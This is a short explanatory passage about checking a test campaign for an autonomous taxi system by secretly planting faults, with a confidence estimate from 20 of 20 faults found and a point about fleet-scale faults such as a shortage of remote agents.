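A reviewer can also test the test campaign by having somebody plant faults in a copy of the system without telling the testers. If the campaign finds 20 out of 20 planted faults, the reviewer can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 86% of faults of that kind. The planted faults should include some that appear only with hundreds of vehicles, such as a shortage of remote agents, because a campaign that finds faults in one taxi well may find none of these.
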